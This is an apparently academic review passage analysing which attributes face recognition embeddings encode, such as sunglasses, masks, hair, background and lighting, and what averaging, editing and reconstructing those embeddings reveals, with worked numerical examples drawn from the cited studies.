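Adding sunglasses to a person's newest photograph greatly reduced its highest similarity to another photograph of the same person. Tian and colleagues measured the change with d′, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. The d′ was 2.6 to 2.8 for the same person, but only 0.3 to 0.5 for the most similar stranger. The correct person still almost always ranked first. The only errors were with AdaFace, for three of the 575 women (0.5%). Also blurring the photographs raised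 the error rate for women to 4.5%. A large change in the embedding can therefore cause few errors until something else makes the match harder.

### Missing eyes or recorded glasses

Sunglasses could lower similarity because they hide the eyes or because the embedding records the glasses. Tian and colleagues tried to reduce the mismatch by adding sunglasses to every gallery photograph too. This recovered 28% to 38% of the lost separation between the right person and the most similar stranger, even though it hid the eyes in more photographs.

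The improvement could mean that the embedding records sunglasses, or only that it loses the information about the eyes. Suppose the eyes account for 36% of an embedding's squared length, and covering them removes that part. The similarity between a covered photograph and an otherwise identical uncovered one is then √0.64 = 0.8. If both are covered, it is 1. For two strangers whose remaining features have a similarity of 0.2, the similarity is 0.16 with one photograph covered and 0.2 with both covered. Covering both photographs therefore widens the gap between the right person and the stranger from 0.64 to 0.8, even though the embeddings contain no information about sunglasses.

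Comparing pairs of strangers in matching sunglasses with the same pairs in different sunglasses would help separate these effects. If the model encodes the glasses themselves, each pair's embeddings should be more similar when the glasses match.

The effect of sunglasses also depends on training. Tian and colleagues trained models on 500,000 photographs and varied the proportion that showed sunglasses. Raising it from 0% to 23% reduced identification errors for women in sunglasses by 43% with real examples and 57% with artificial ones. Average accuracy on five standard benchmarks barely changed, so those benchmarks would not have revealed the difference. The effect also varies between recognition models. In *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025), a study of whether search results reveal if a person is in the gallery at all, sunglasses caused a large drop in accuracy with FaceNet and ArcFace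 embeddings but a more moderate one with AdaFace and TransFace.

### Face masks

Masks cover the lower half of the face. The US standards agency NIST (2020) tested their effect on face recognition by digitally adding masks of various shapes and colours to photographs from immigration applications and border crossings. In July 2020, NIST reported that false matches became slightly less common when only the new photograph had a mask. When both photographs had masks, NIST found that most algorithms had false match rates 10 to 100 times higher than when the stored photograph was unmasked.

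Embeddings could produce this pattern by recording the masks, which would give two masked strangers something in common. But losing information about the mouth and chin could also raise the similarity between them, as in the example with the eyes. Mask colour is better evidence that the covering itself matters, because black masks caused more errors than surgical blue ones, although NIST did not have time to test colour fully.

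Part of a mask's effect on the embedding seems regular enough to correct. *Self-restrained Triplet Loss for Accurate Masked Face Recognition* (2021) processes embeddings of masked faces to make them behave more like embeddings of unmasked ones. This improved matching for three recognition models on both real and artificial masks. The correction can remove changes that masks cause in most people's embeddings, but it cannot recover the shape of a hidden chin unless the visible part of the face predicts it.

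Testing real masks matters because digital ones may not have the same effect. *MFR 2021* (2021), a report on a masked face recognition competition, cites work that questions whether simulated masks represent real ones. The same concern applies to blocks and sunglasses.

It can also be hard to measure how much of a face is covered. *PLGSA-Transformer* (2026) describes a system that estimates this amount and adjusts its matching threshold accordingly. Its estimates for all the test photographs fell between 0.43 and 0.52 and did not clearly separate correct matches from incorrect ones. The photographs may have varied too little in how much of the face was covered, and the system had no direct training labels for this amount.

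### Glasses and hats in single units

Diniz and Schwartz (2021), in *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, looked for glasses and hats inside the recognition model instead of in reconstructions. They trained simple classifiers on the hidden layers of ResNet-50 recognition models and also tested individual units, each of which outputs a single number. The best unit predicted glasses with 96.1% accuracy and hats with 96.3% on CelebA.

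Few people in CelebA wear glasses or hats, so these figures need to be compared with the base rates. *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes* (Zhang, Bieri and Günther, 2024) reports that 6.5% of the training photographs show glasses and 4.9% show hats. The table compares Diniz and Schwartz's results with the accuracy of always giving the more common answer, calculated from those rates.

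| Attribute | Always the more common answer | Best single unit | Best whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 93.5% | 96.1% | 98.3% |
| Hat | 95.1% | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| Narrow eyes | 88.4% | 75.2% | 71.3% |
| Necklace | 87.9% | 54.7% | 62.7% |
| Average of 40 attributes | 80.6% | 77.4% | 83.1% |

The best units beat the base rate by only 2.6 percentage points for glasses and 1.2 for hats. These accuracies are consistent with a predictor that misses as many as 60% of the people with glasses and about three quarters of those with hats. Similarly, Li and colleagues' ArcFace predictor only equalled the baseline for hats.

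However, Diniz and Schwartz trained their classifiers on samples in which half the photographs showed the attribute. This balance avoids a bias towards "no hat", so errors should be spread more evenly between people with and without hats. It also explains how the best unit could score far below the base rate for necklaces. In Zhang and colleagues' classifiers, which worked directly from photographs, balancing reduced the share of hats missed from 7.8% to 2.8% but raised false alarms from 0.4% to 1.5%. The single units therefore probably detect glasses and hats much better than their small gains over the base rates suggest. Reporting misses and false alarms separately could confirm this.

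Incorrect labels probably explain few of the errors for glasses. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) found that two people labelling 1,000 photographs disagreed about glasses in only 3 cases and about hats in 14, mostly over head coverings such as scarves and visors.

A more important limitation is that the best unit could come from any hidden layer, and later layers may discard its information. Diniz and Schwartz found that near the end of the network, a few units did much worse than the whole layer for most attributes. They suggest that the information there is spread across many units. So a single unit that detects glasses is not evidence that one number in the embedding does the same.

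The balanced accuracies that Terhörst and colleagues measured are better evidence about the embedding itself. With ArcFace embeddings, their predictor reached 98.7% for glasses and 99.0% for hats on the half of the CelebA photographs where it was most confident.

Diniz and Schwartz also argue that the network encodes glasses and hats because they help recognition, since people often have favourite accessories. Being able to predict accessories from an embedding does not show that they help recognition. *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (2025) instead examined which parts of a photograph affect recognition most. Glasses had more influence than their size would suggest, making up 0.38% of all pixels but 1.53% of the most influential 0.01%. Hats had less, at 2.23% and 0.88%. But glasses sit over the eyes, which also had a large influence for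 their size, so some of the apparent effect of glasses may come from the eyes behind them.

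## Background, lighting and hair

Background and hair mostly lie around the face, so they can influence an embedding only if the crop includes them. Lighting changes the appearance of the face itself. Hair is the hardest of the three to interpret because some of its features last for years and others can change within hours.

### How much the crop includes

Cao and colleagues use 224-pixel crops that include the whole head. The crop's position varies randomly during training, so the amount of hair and background at each edge varies too. ArcFace models usually use aligned 112-pixel crops, which are generally tighter but can still contain a lot of hair. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues, 2022) measured the share of such crops that is hair in MORPH, a collection of mugshot-style photographs. For white women, the share was most often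 between 40% and 50%. For African-American women it varied widely between 10% and 50%, and for men it was mostly below 20%.

Križaj and colleagues cropped their photographs to the detector's window before scaling them to 224 by 224 pixels, and they mention no added margin. The images given to their VGG-16 and ResNet-50 models may therefore contain less background than Cao and colleagues' crops.

These differences make it risky to compare results from different crops. If one model's reconstruction shows long hair and another's does not, the second model may have discarded the hair or never received it. Giving both models the same crop does not fully solve the problem, because the crop may differ from one model's training pictures. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Deep Learning Based Representation for Face Recognition* (2016) reports that VGG-Face, an early recognition model, became more accurate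 when the crop included the ears and hair, possibly because its training photographs had shown whole heads. A fair comparison needs models trained on identical crops.

Wider crops can also help because they contain more information. *Exploring Factors for Improving Low Resolution Face Recognition* (2019) tested six crop sizes on eight recognition models and found that a wider crop improved identification, especially for low-resolution faces. *Person Recognition in Personal Photo Collections* (2017) found that crops of the head outperformed crops of the face by about 10 percentage points in family-album photographs.

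### Recognising people without their faces

People can often match two photographs of a person without seeing the face. In 2009, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether each of 6,000 pairs of LFW photographs showed the same person. With ten answers averaged per pair, they were right for 99.20% of pairs when they saw the full photographs, 97.53% when they saw little besides the face, and 94.27% when the face was blacked out.

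LFW photographs extend well beyond the head, so the workers could use clothing, a press-conference backdrop or a sports field as well as hair. The researchers concluded that recognition software should ignore everything outside the face, because these clues could raise benchmark scores without helping in real use.

Neural networks can also use the surroundings to identify people, even within a much smaller area. In *DeepFake Detection Based on Discrepancies Between Faces and their Context*, Nirkin, Wolf and colleagues (2020) enlarged each detected face box by 20% and separated the face from the rest of the box. They trained three networks to name 8,631 people from VGGFace2 and tested the networks on other photographs.

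| Part of the crop | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Surroundings only (such as hair, ears and neck) | 87.06% |
| Face only | 95.10% |
| Both | 96.98% |

Adding the surroundings to the face reduced the error rate by 38%, from 4.90% to 3.02%. This helps explain why a model trained only on identity labels does not learn to ignore hair and background, since using those cues can lower its training loss.

The 87.06% reflects more than hair. Several photographs of a person may come from the same event, with the same clothes and backdrop, and cutting out the face leaves its outline visible. Nirkin and colleagues also trained one network on the surroundings, whereas an ordinary recognition model can rely on the face.

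Ordinary models seem to depend mostly on the face. *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* estimated which pixels contribute most to the similarity between two photographs of the same person. Across nine recognition models, the centre of the face generally mattered most, and the nose alone made up 18.9% to 29.7% of the most important areas. Covering the pixels the method selected lowered the similarity by 0.115 on average, compared with 0.029 for random positions, so the method finds areas that affect it.

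### Background in the reconstructions

Križaj and colleagues' reconstructions from VGG-16 embeddings keep much of the original background, while those from ResNet-50 embeddings mostly lose it. This difference could explain ResNet-50's lower PSNR even if its decoder is just as good. PSNR gives every pixel equal weight, so the score falls when the embedding doesn't encode the background.

Suppose the face fills 60% of the crop and both decoders reproduce it equally well, with a mean squared error of 600. In the other 40%, the error is 1,400 for VGG-16 and 3,900 for ResNet-50. A decoder that always drew the average background would have an error of 3,900 if those pixels typically varied by about 62 on the 0–255 scale. The totals are:

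VGG-16: 0.6 × 600 + 0.4 × 1,400 = 920, or 18.5 decibels

ResNet-50: 0.6 × 600 + 0.4 × 3,900 = 1,920, or 15.3 decibels

These scores are close to the 18.44 and 15.28 decibels that Križaj and colleagues measured with ResNet-50 as the perceptual network. In the example, the lower score is lower only because the recognition model discards the background, as it should, and a better decoder could not recover it.

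Križaj and colleagues similarly attribute the lower scores to the loss of pose and background, but they report PSNR only for the whole image. Separate scores for the face, hair and background would help test this explanation. A larger error on the face would not necessarily mean a worse decoder, though, because drawing the head at the wrong angle also puts the eyes and mouth in the wrong place.

A decoder could also reconstruct the correct background even if the embedding contained nothing about it. VGGFace2 includes many athletes and politicians, so a decoder could learn that a particular tennis player usually appears in front of a green court, then draw the court whenever it recognises that player.

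Replacing the background while leaving the person's pixels unchanged would rule this out. None of the 20 kinds of edit in *CounterFace* changes the background. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) uses artificial faces and turns everything outside the head white before testing, partly because some pictures had artefacts there and partly because the background might influence human judges. Comparing each face's embeddings before and after this step would have shown how much the surroundings matter.

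Background may also be useful during training. In *Analyzing the Impact of Shape & Context on the Face Recognition Performance*, Banerjee, Scheirer and colleagues (2022) created training pictures from 3D face models, tested whether adding context and background pixels improved recognition, and concluded that contextual data is important for training. A model may need training on varied backgrounds to learn to ignore them, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the trained model recognises people by their backgrounds.

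### Lighting

Lighting is hard to separate from identity because a face's brightness depends on both the light and the skin. Skin that reflects 60% of the light under a half-strength lamp looks as bright as skin that reflects 30% under a full-strength lamp. A dark face in a reconstruction could therefore come from an embedding that records dim lighting or one that records dark skin. The colour histograms that Li and colleagues predicted have the same ambiguity.

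The direction of the light is better evidence because it can change between photographs of the same person. If a decoder repeatedly puts shadows on the correct cheek, it must be using information about the particular photograph. Križaj and colleagues found that differences in lighting remained visible with both softmax and ArcFace training, although they judged this by eye.

Training can discourage a model from relying on colour. Cao and colleagues converted training photographs to greyscale with a probability of 20%, without changing the identity label. A model that depends heavily on colour will do worse on the greyscale photographs. But the other 80% still contain colour, which may still be useful, so this step does not force the model to remove colour from the embedding.

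### Hair as part of identity

Natural hair texture or a receding hairline can help identify someone for years, while a haircut or dye can make the same person look different. Hair also correlates with sex and age, so a decoder can often generate plausible hair from sex and age alone.

MORPH is useful for studying hair because its photographs have the same grey background, controlled lighting and mostly neutral expressions. Bhatta and colleagues used it to compare the similarity scores of people with different hair:

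- **Baldness.** Among African-American men, pairs of different people were most similar when both were bald and least similar when only one was.
- **Facial hair.** Among white men, similarity was lower when one photograph showed facial hair and the other did not. This was true both for different people and for two photographs of the same man.
- **Amount of hair.** Among white women, similarity was lower when hair filled less than 25% of one crop and more than 50% of the other, again for both kinds of pair.

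Hair hiding part of the face could explain the result for women. As with sunglasses, two embeddings that lack the same features can be more alike than a complete one and an incomplete one. Hidden features are less likely to explain the result for baldness, since a bald head leaves the face uncovered, but bald men may also be similar in age. The facial hair result compares photographs of the same person, so differences in identity and sex can't explain it, but photographs with and without a beard may be further apart in time.

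Bhatta and colleagues then asked whether hair explains why recognition models make more errors with women. They removed photographs of bald people and people with facial hair. For each remaining photograph of a woman, they chose the photograph of a man with the most similar hair region, using

IoU = (pixels that are hair in both photographs) / (pixels that are hair in either)

They kept only pairs with an IoU (intersection over union) above 0.8. The table shows the gap between women's and men's similarity scores for ArcFace, measured by d′, where zero means the average scores are the same.

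| Photographs | Different people: before | After | Same person: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH, white | 0.246 | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.004 |
| MORPH, African-American | 0.509 | 0.129 | 0.283 | 0.003 |
| Bhatta and colleagues' own, white | 0.224 | 0.061 | 0.228 | 0.000 |

The same-person gap seems to disappear, but the matching left few same-person pairs. For white people in MORPH, the matched set has 684 photographs of 481 women and 684 photographs of 522 men, so most people appear only once.

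To check whether chance could explain the smaller gaps, Bhatta and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of the same size. For pairs of images of the same white person, the random sets had an average gap of 0.402 with a standard deviation of 0.252. The matched set's gap of 0.004 is only 1.6 standard deviations lower, which is weak evidence. For pairs of different African-American people, the random sets had an average gap of 0.503 with a standard deviation of 0.019. The matched set's gap of 0.129 is about 20 standard deviations lower, so chance is not a plausible explanation for that reduction.

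Beards may be part of the reason. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (Albiero, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) had compared women's and men's photographs that showed similar amounts of the face, without accounting for beards. On MORPH, the models then rejected same-person pairs of women no more often than those of men, but they still falsely matched different women more often. Together, the two studies suggest that beards help recognition models tell men apart.

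Software reported facial hair in 70% of MORPH's photographs of white men and 90% of those of African-American men. The 90% figure is probably too high, because in a check of 100 clean-shaven African-American men, the software reported facial hair for 68.

In *A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics*, Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2021) tested FaceNet and ArcFace on a much larger set of photographs from VGGFace2 and found that hairstyle and hair colour affected the accuracy of both. They caution that sex and ethnicity may explain some of these differences in accuracy.

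### Changing the hair of the same person

CounterFace avoids much of this confusion by editing the hair of artificial people. It has up to 75 pairs for each edit in each of eight groups, defined by sex and ethnicity. In a survey covering part of the dataset, for 95% of pairs, most respondents agreed that the person stayed the same. The table shows how many edited pairs three recognition models rejected, at a false match rate of 0.1%. Each range runs from the group with the fewest rejections to the group with the most.

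| Edit | AdaFace | MagFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 0–4% | 1–33% | 32–79% |
| Buzz cut | 0–9% | 0–9% | 0–9% |
| Shoulder-length hair | 0–28% | 0–37% | 1–36% |

FaceNet often failed to match people after the software made them bald, but rarely after a buzz cut, so hair length alone is probably not the cause. AdaFace accepted nearly all the bald pairs, so the edits probably did not change the rest of the face beyond recognition. This FaceNet model was trained on VGGFace2's photographs of whole heads, which may have made it depend more on hair, but its architecture also differs from AdaFace's.

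An embedding can encode hair even if changing the hair rarely causes a rejection. If it didn't encode hair, two photographs that differ only in the hair would have a similarity close to 1. AdaFace's threshold was 0.467, so the edit could roughly halve the similarity without causing a rejection. FaceNet's threshold was 0.76, so a drop of about 0.25 was enough to cause one. The similarity scores would be more informative than the rejection rate.

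Researchers could test whether an embedding records a particular hairstyle by photographing each person in two different wigs during one session, with the same pose, lighting and background. An attribute predictor trained on other people would then match each person's two embeddings to the two wigs. Identity, sex and age could not help it, because they would be the same in both photographs. With 100 people, random guessing would match the embeddings correctly for 60 or more of them only about 3% of the time.

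The wigs should cover the same parts of the face and differ in something like colour or curl. Otherwise, the predictor could succeed by detecting how much of the forehead is visible. If a decoder also drew the right wig in each case, this would show that the embedding contains enough information to picture the hairstyle. It would be stronger evidence than the agreement on hair shade and baldness that Rubab and colleagues measured, because sex and age could partly explain that agreement.

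### Training a model to ignore hair

Another way to study hair is to train a model to discard it and see whether recognition suffers. Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Better, and the Best*, tried this with 19 attributes in five groups:

| Group | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Eye region | Bags under the eyes, bushy eyebrows, arched eyebrows, eyeglasses, no eyewear |
| Mouth | Big lips, lipstick |
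| Nose | Big nose, pointy nose |
| Hair | Bald, wavy hair, receding hairline, fringe, sideburns, black hair, blond hair, grey hair |
| Accessories | Hat, earrings |

They trained a transformer on about 252,000 photographs, aligned and cropped to 112 by 112 pixels. The total loss was

L = L_identity + 5 L_predict + 2 L_suppress

L_identity is CosFace, a margin-based loss similar to ArcFace. The other two terms measure how badly small additional networks predict the chosen attributes from the embedding. For attributes in L_predict, the recognition model learns to make prediction easier. For those in L_suppress, a gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the training signal before it reaches the recognition model. This has the same effect as the minus sign in Li's loss for expression.

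Dias and colleagues suppressed only accessories and hair, each in a separate experiment. In both, the model also learned to predict the eye, mouth and nose attributes. They tested each version on four benchmarks, one of which, ECAF, has two tests involving children. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each version classified correctly.

| Training | Average | ECAF, two child photographs | ECAF, adult and child photographs | AgeDB | CALFW | CACD-VS |
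|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity only | 84.13 | 79.35 | 75.08 | 81.97 | 86.58 | 97.65 |
| Predict eyes, mouth and nose | 84.66 | 80.50 | 76.17 | 83.08 | 86.10 | 97.47 |
| Also suppress accessories | 84.74 | 80.30 | 76.53 | 83.12 | 86.08 | 97.65 |
| Also suppress hair | 84.04 | 78.35 | 75.75 | 82.83 | 86.30 | 96.95 |

Suppressing accessories raised average accuracy by only 0.08 percentage points. Dias and colleagues count this as an improvement, but they report no repeated training runs, so the gain could be due to chance. Suppressing hair lowered the average by 0.62 points. Most of that fall comes from pairs of child photographs, where accuracy dropped by 2.15 points. Accuracy on CALFW rose slightly.

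Training the model to predict hair as the only attribute instead raised average accuracy from 84.13% to 84.52%. Dias and colleagues suggest that hair helps because it changes little across each person's photographs in common datasets. A model could then learn to rely on hair as a shortcut, which would fail when someone gets a haircut.

To test this idea, they trained simple classifiers on the attribute labels alone. The classifier trained on hair labels could tell whether two photographs showed the same person with 79.81% accuracy, compared with 75.07% to 77.32% for the other groups of labels. Chance is 50%. However, the hair group has an advantage because it has eight labels, while the others have only two to five.

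The 75.07% for accessories is surprisingly high for two yes-or-no labels. A classifier that accepts a pair whenever both labels match could reach 75% if, for example, both matched in 95% of same-person pairs and at least one differed in 55% of different-person pairs. People often take off hats and earrings, so such consistency seems unlikely. The way the pairs were selected may have raised the scores for all five groups.

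Suppressing hair may also have lowered accuracy for other reasons. Baldness, grey hair and sideburns are related to age and sex, so a model that learns to hide them may discard other information about age and sex. This explanation doesn't fit well with the large drop in accuracy on photographs of children, since few children are bald or grey. The suppression could also have disrupted training in general.

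Dias and colleagues, like Li, do not report how well the suppressed attributes could be predicted from the finished embeddings, so it is unclear how much information about hair the model lost. Repeating the experiment with randomly shuffled hair labels would show whether the suppression procedure itself reduces accuracy.

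## Averaged and edited embeddings

A decoder accepts any vector of the right length, including one that did not come from a photograph. Researchers can therefore average several embeddings, replace part of one, or add a fixed vector to one, and then decode the result. There is no original photograph to compare with the decoded image, so they check whether the image changes as expected. For example, if adding the same vector to many people's embeddings puts glasses on all the decoded faces, the recognition model probably represents glasses similarly for different people.

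Rubab and colleagues obtained plausible faces even from randomly transformed embeddings, so a plausible face does not prove that the vector resembles a real embedding. A better check is to run the recognition model on the decoded picture and compare the new embedding with the decoder's input vector. Kansy and colleagues did this for two people, using single embeddings and an average for each person. Every new embedding was close enough to its input vector to count as the same person. This is a loose standard, because two photographs of one person can differ a lot and still match.

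### Averaging photographs of one person

Križaj and colleagues decoded averages of randomly chosen embeddings from 500 LFW photographs of one person. As they averaged more embeddings, the face became better aligned, more frontal and more evenly lit, with a more neutral expression. The effect was clearer for VGG-16 than for ResNet-50, whose reconstructions varied less to begin with.

Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose the embedding of photograph i is

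eᵢ = μ + vᵢ

where μ is the same for all photographs of the person and vᵢ is specific to one photograph. The average of n embeddings is then

μ + (v₁ + … + vₙ) / n

If the vᵢ are independent and have mean zero and mean squared length σ², the second term has mean squared length σ²/n. Averaging ten photographs therefore reduces the variance to a tenth of its original value, and the typical length of the variation to about a third.

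Averaging the embeddings of only two photographs can cancel opposite poses. If turning the head left adds a vector p and turning it right adds −p, the average contains neither, and the decoder draws a frontal face even if the model stores no frontal view of the person. The decoder may also draw a frontal face because the average contains little information about pose and most LFW photographs are nearly frontal.

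In real models the cancellation is probably incomplete. In Plesh and colleagues' two-dimensional maps, the average embeddings at five head angles, from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right, formed a horseshoe for all three recognition models. If the frontal average is at (0, 0) and the two turned averages are at (−1, 0.5) and (1, 0.5), the midpoint of the turned averages is (0, 0.5), which is 0.5 away from the frontal average. If a decoder draws a frontal face from this midpoint, its image doesn't show that difference.

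Expressions do not cancel in the same way, because a smile has no opposite to offset it. If someone smiles in 40% of the photographs, the average should contain about 40% of the change a smile makes. The neutral faces may therefore partly reflect how the decoder renders a weak smile.

Averaging embeddings only from photographs with the head turned left would help separate these explanations. If the embeddings record pose, the reconstruction should stay turned left no matter how many are averaged.

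### Why matching improves and then levels off

Križaj and colleagues also used VGG-16 to test averaging on the 50 people with the most photographs in LFW. They measured the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random same-person pair scores higher than a random different-person pair.

| Embeddings averaged | AUC | Pairs of scores in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9707 | 2.93% |
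| 5 | 0.9979 | 0.21% |
| 10 | 0.9994 | 0.06% |
| 15 | 0.9994 | 0.06% |
| 20 | 0.9995 | 0.05% |

The legend of their plot labels these numbers as clusters, but the caption and the text both describe averages of that many embeddings.

The levelling off follows from the same arithmetic. If embeddings have length 1 and two photographs of a person have an average similarity of ρ, the average of n embeddings has a squared length of about ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. Its cosine similarity to a new photograph of that person is therefore about

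ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If ρ is 0.70, the similarity rises from 0.70 with one embedding to 0.80 with five and 0.82 with ten. It cannot exceed 0.84, because the new photograph still has its own variation. Five embeddings provide about three quarters of the possible gain. If the similarity to strangers starts close to zero, it stays close to zero.

Only independent variation shrinks as 1/n. If someone wears the same hat in every photograph, the hat's effect becomes part of μ, and averaging preserves it. The survey *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) also notes that plain averaging gives low-quality and redundant images the same weight as good ones. *TransFIRA+* (2026) warns that even a few unrecognisable images can corrupt a template. It discards images whose embeddings it predicts to be closer to another person's centre than to the right one, and gives more weight to those it expects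 to be near the right centre.

Pose and image quality probably account for much of the variation that averaging has to remove. *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition* (2026) compared benchmarks and found that these two properties caused the largest shifts in the statistics of each person's cluster of embeddings, and that poorer images spread the cluster out.

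Averaging does not always help. *VTF900* (2026) tested five recognition models on ordinary and thermal photographs. Averaging the embeddings of the stored photographs improved every measure for all five models. Also averaging those of the new photographs improved results for the four strongest models but worsened some for a VGG-16 model, whose embeddings were less consistent. The 1/n rule predicts a large benefit for inconsistent embeddings only if their errors are independent and centred on the right person.

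### Cluster centres

Križaj and colleagues also divided the 500 photographs into clusters and decoded the average embedding of each cluster. They used agglomerative clustering, which starts with each embedding in its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups.

With VGG-16, the reconstructed cluster centres differed in pose and expression, and some had hats or sunglasses. These centres are also averages. Averaging produces a plain frontal face when the photographs vary in different ways, but when most photographs in a cluster show sunglasses, the average keeps the effect of the sunglasses.

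The photographs all show the same person, so the decoder cannot be inferring the sunglasses from the person's identity, but it could still rely on other correlations. For example, if the person wears sunglasses mainly outdoors, the clusters could reflect bright light, and the decoder could be adding the sunglasses. Counting the photographs with sunglasses in each cluster would test, without the decoder, whether the clusters differ in sunglasses. Repeating the count with only outdoor photographs would help separate the effect of sunglasses from that of light.

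The cluster centres from ResNet-50 looked more alike, and Križaj and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 makes each person's embeddings more compact. This is consistent with its better matching, but the pictures are indirect evidence because the decoder may draw small differences too faintly to see. Comparing the distances between one person's cluster centres with the distances between different people would measure compactness directly.

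Clustering also does not prove that the embeddings form separate groups. The algorithm would divide a continuous range of head angles into clusters too, and their centres would show different poses.

### Directions from differences of averages

Subtracting one group's average embedding from another's gives a direction for the property that separates the groups. For glasses, the direction is

d = (average embedding with glasses) − (average embedding without glasses)

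Adding αd to an embedding should then add glasses, with α controlling the strength. Kansy and colleagues used FFHQ to calculate such directions for properties including glasses, beards and baldness. Age is continuous, so they compared people below the 10th percentile with those above the 90th.

The two groups contain different people, so the direction includes any other average difference between them. If people with glasses are 45 years old on average and the others are 30, the glasses direction also includes 15 years of ageing. Even a correct direction can change several visible features. Leroy and colleagues point out that changing someone's age may also change their hair colour.

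Glasses appeared when Kansy and colleagues made faces older. They could have come from the decoder or from the age direction, because both were based on FFHQ photographs. If glasses still appeared after recalculating the direction using only people without glasses, the decoder would be the more likely source.

Plesh and colleagues reduced this problem by using Multi-PIE, a set of more than 750,000 photographs of 337 people, taken in a laboratory with controlled pose, lighting and expression. When the same people appear equally often in both groups, their identities cancel out in the subtraction. Plesh and colleagues then applied the directions to a photograph from another dataset and decoded the results with the Deep Face Decoder.

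For the VGG-16 and ResNet-50 models trained with softmax, the pose directions turned the head with few side effects. The ArcFace model responded less, which may mean it is more robust to pose. Expression directions also worked, most clearly for VGG-16, and the expressions kept getting stronger as α rose from 1 to 2. Reconstructions from VGG-16 embeddings reproduced both the brightness and the direction of the light, while the other two models seemed to encode mainly average brightness.

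Large values of α can move a vector outside the range of plausible embeddings. Kansy and colleagues observed artefacts when they took large steps along the directions in which embeddings vary most. A distorted face produced by a large step is therefore weak evidence about what the model encodes.

### Directions from regression

Plesh and colleagues also used linear regression, which finds the weights β that best predict a label y, such as head angle, from the embedding e:

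ŷ = β₀ + β · e

They then treated β as a direction and moved the embedding along it. For pose, this worked for the softmax ResNet-50 but not for the other two models. Plesh and colleagues suggest that the shape of the pose path explains the difference. On a horseshoe-shaped path, the steps from a frontal face to a left-facing one and to a right-facing one are not exact opposites, so no single straight direction fits both.

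Another reason may be that the best direction for predicting a property is not always the direction in which that property moves the embedding. Suppose glasses raise the first number of an embedding by 1, brighter light raises the first and second numbers equally, and nothing else affects them. Subtracting the second number from the first then predicts glasses perfectly, so β is (1, −1). But putting on glasses moves the embedding by (1, 0). Moving along β also lowers the second number, so the decoder may draw the face in dimmer light. This could help explain why the lighting direction for the ArcFace model also changed other features of the face.

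To move a prediction from ŷ to a target value y*, Plesh and colleagues' formula adds (y* − ŷ)β to the embedding. This changes the prediction by (y* − ŷ)‖β‖², so it reaches the target only if β has length 1. Unless their software rescales β, some of the failures could also come from steps that were much too short or too long.

### Nose length, beards and the comparison score

Plesh and colleagues wanted to explain similarity scores, because a single score does not show which facial features made two faces look alike. Their third method needs no attribute labels. They copied one region, such as the nose, from many photographs into the same surrounding face, and repeated this with other surrounding faces. They then subtracted the average embedding for each surrounding face and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the resulting embeddings varied most.

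Judged by eye, the first three directions for the nose corresponded to its length, the prominence of its bridge and its width. Those for the eye region corresponded to sunken or shadowed eyes, eyebrow thickness and iris colour. For the lower face, facial hair came first, followed by cheekbones and the distance from nose to mouth. Plesh and colleagues find this concerning because people can change their facial hair quickly.

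The method limits the original changes to one region, so background and hairstyle cannot influence the directions. But the ranking depends on both how sensitive the model is to each feature and how much that feature varied among the 163 photographs. The published pictures all start from one person, so it is unclear how well the labels apply to other people.

These directions do not yet explain a score. If v₁, …, v_d are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another that together span the whole space, the similarity of two length-1 embeddings a and b is

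a · b = (a · v₁)(b · v₁) + … + (a · v_d)(b · v_d)

Each product is one direction's contribution to the similarity score. If nose length contributed 0.03 to a score of 0.60, it would explain little of the match. Plesh and colleagues do not report these contributions. Directions from different facial regions may also overlap, in which case adding their contributions would count some of the similarity twice.

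### Splitting an embedding into identity and gender

*Learning privacy-enhancing face representations through feature disentanglement* (Bortolato, Ivanovska and colleagues, 2020) introduced PFRNet, which tries to separate gender from the rest of an embedding. One small network converts a 512-number ResNet-50 embedding into an identity part z of 496 numbers, and another converts it into a gender part g of 16 numbers. A third network rebuilds the embedding from both parts.

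The training loss has three components. The first penalises errors in the rebuilt embedding, so that the two parts together keep its information. The second is

‖⟨zᵏ⟩_women − ⟨zᵏ⟩_men‖, for k = 1 and k = 2

where ⟨ ⟩ is an average over a group and the power applies to each number separately. It pushes the averages and average squares of the identity part to be the same for women and men. The third component pushes the corresponding averages of the gender part apart.

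Bortolato and colleagues tested the parts with face matching and with a gender classifier based on logistic regression, a linear method. The equal error rate is the error at the threshold where false accepts and false rejects are equally common. Guessing would give about 50% for both measures.

| Dataset and measure | Original embedding | Identity part | Gender part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, gender errors | 1.8% | 43.5% | 2.6% |
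| CelebA, equal error rate | 5.9% | 8.6% | 23.8% |
| LFW, gender errors | 4.9% | 41.4% | 6.1% |
| LFW, equal error rate | 1.8% | 2.8% | 24.9% |
| Adience, gender errors | 14.5% | 50.2% | 15.7% |
| Adience, equal error rate | 5.6% | 6.4% | 25.8% |

The gender part also contains information about identity. If half of the different-person pairs have the same gender, a system that used only gender could reach an equal error rate of about 33%. The gender part has a lower rate, 24% to 26%.

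Križaj and colleagues took the embeddings of a few CelebA photographs, replaced either the gender part or the identity part with an average, and decoded the results into images. Replacing the gender part with the average for women made the faces look female, the average for men made them look male, and the overall average made them look androgynous. The person remained recognisable to some degree in all three cases. Replacing the identity part changed the person substantially but had little effect on apparent gender, whether the average came from women, men or everyone.

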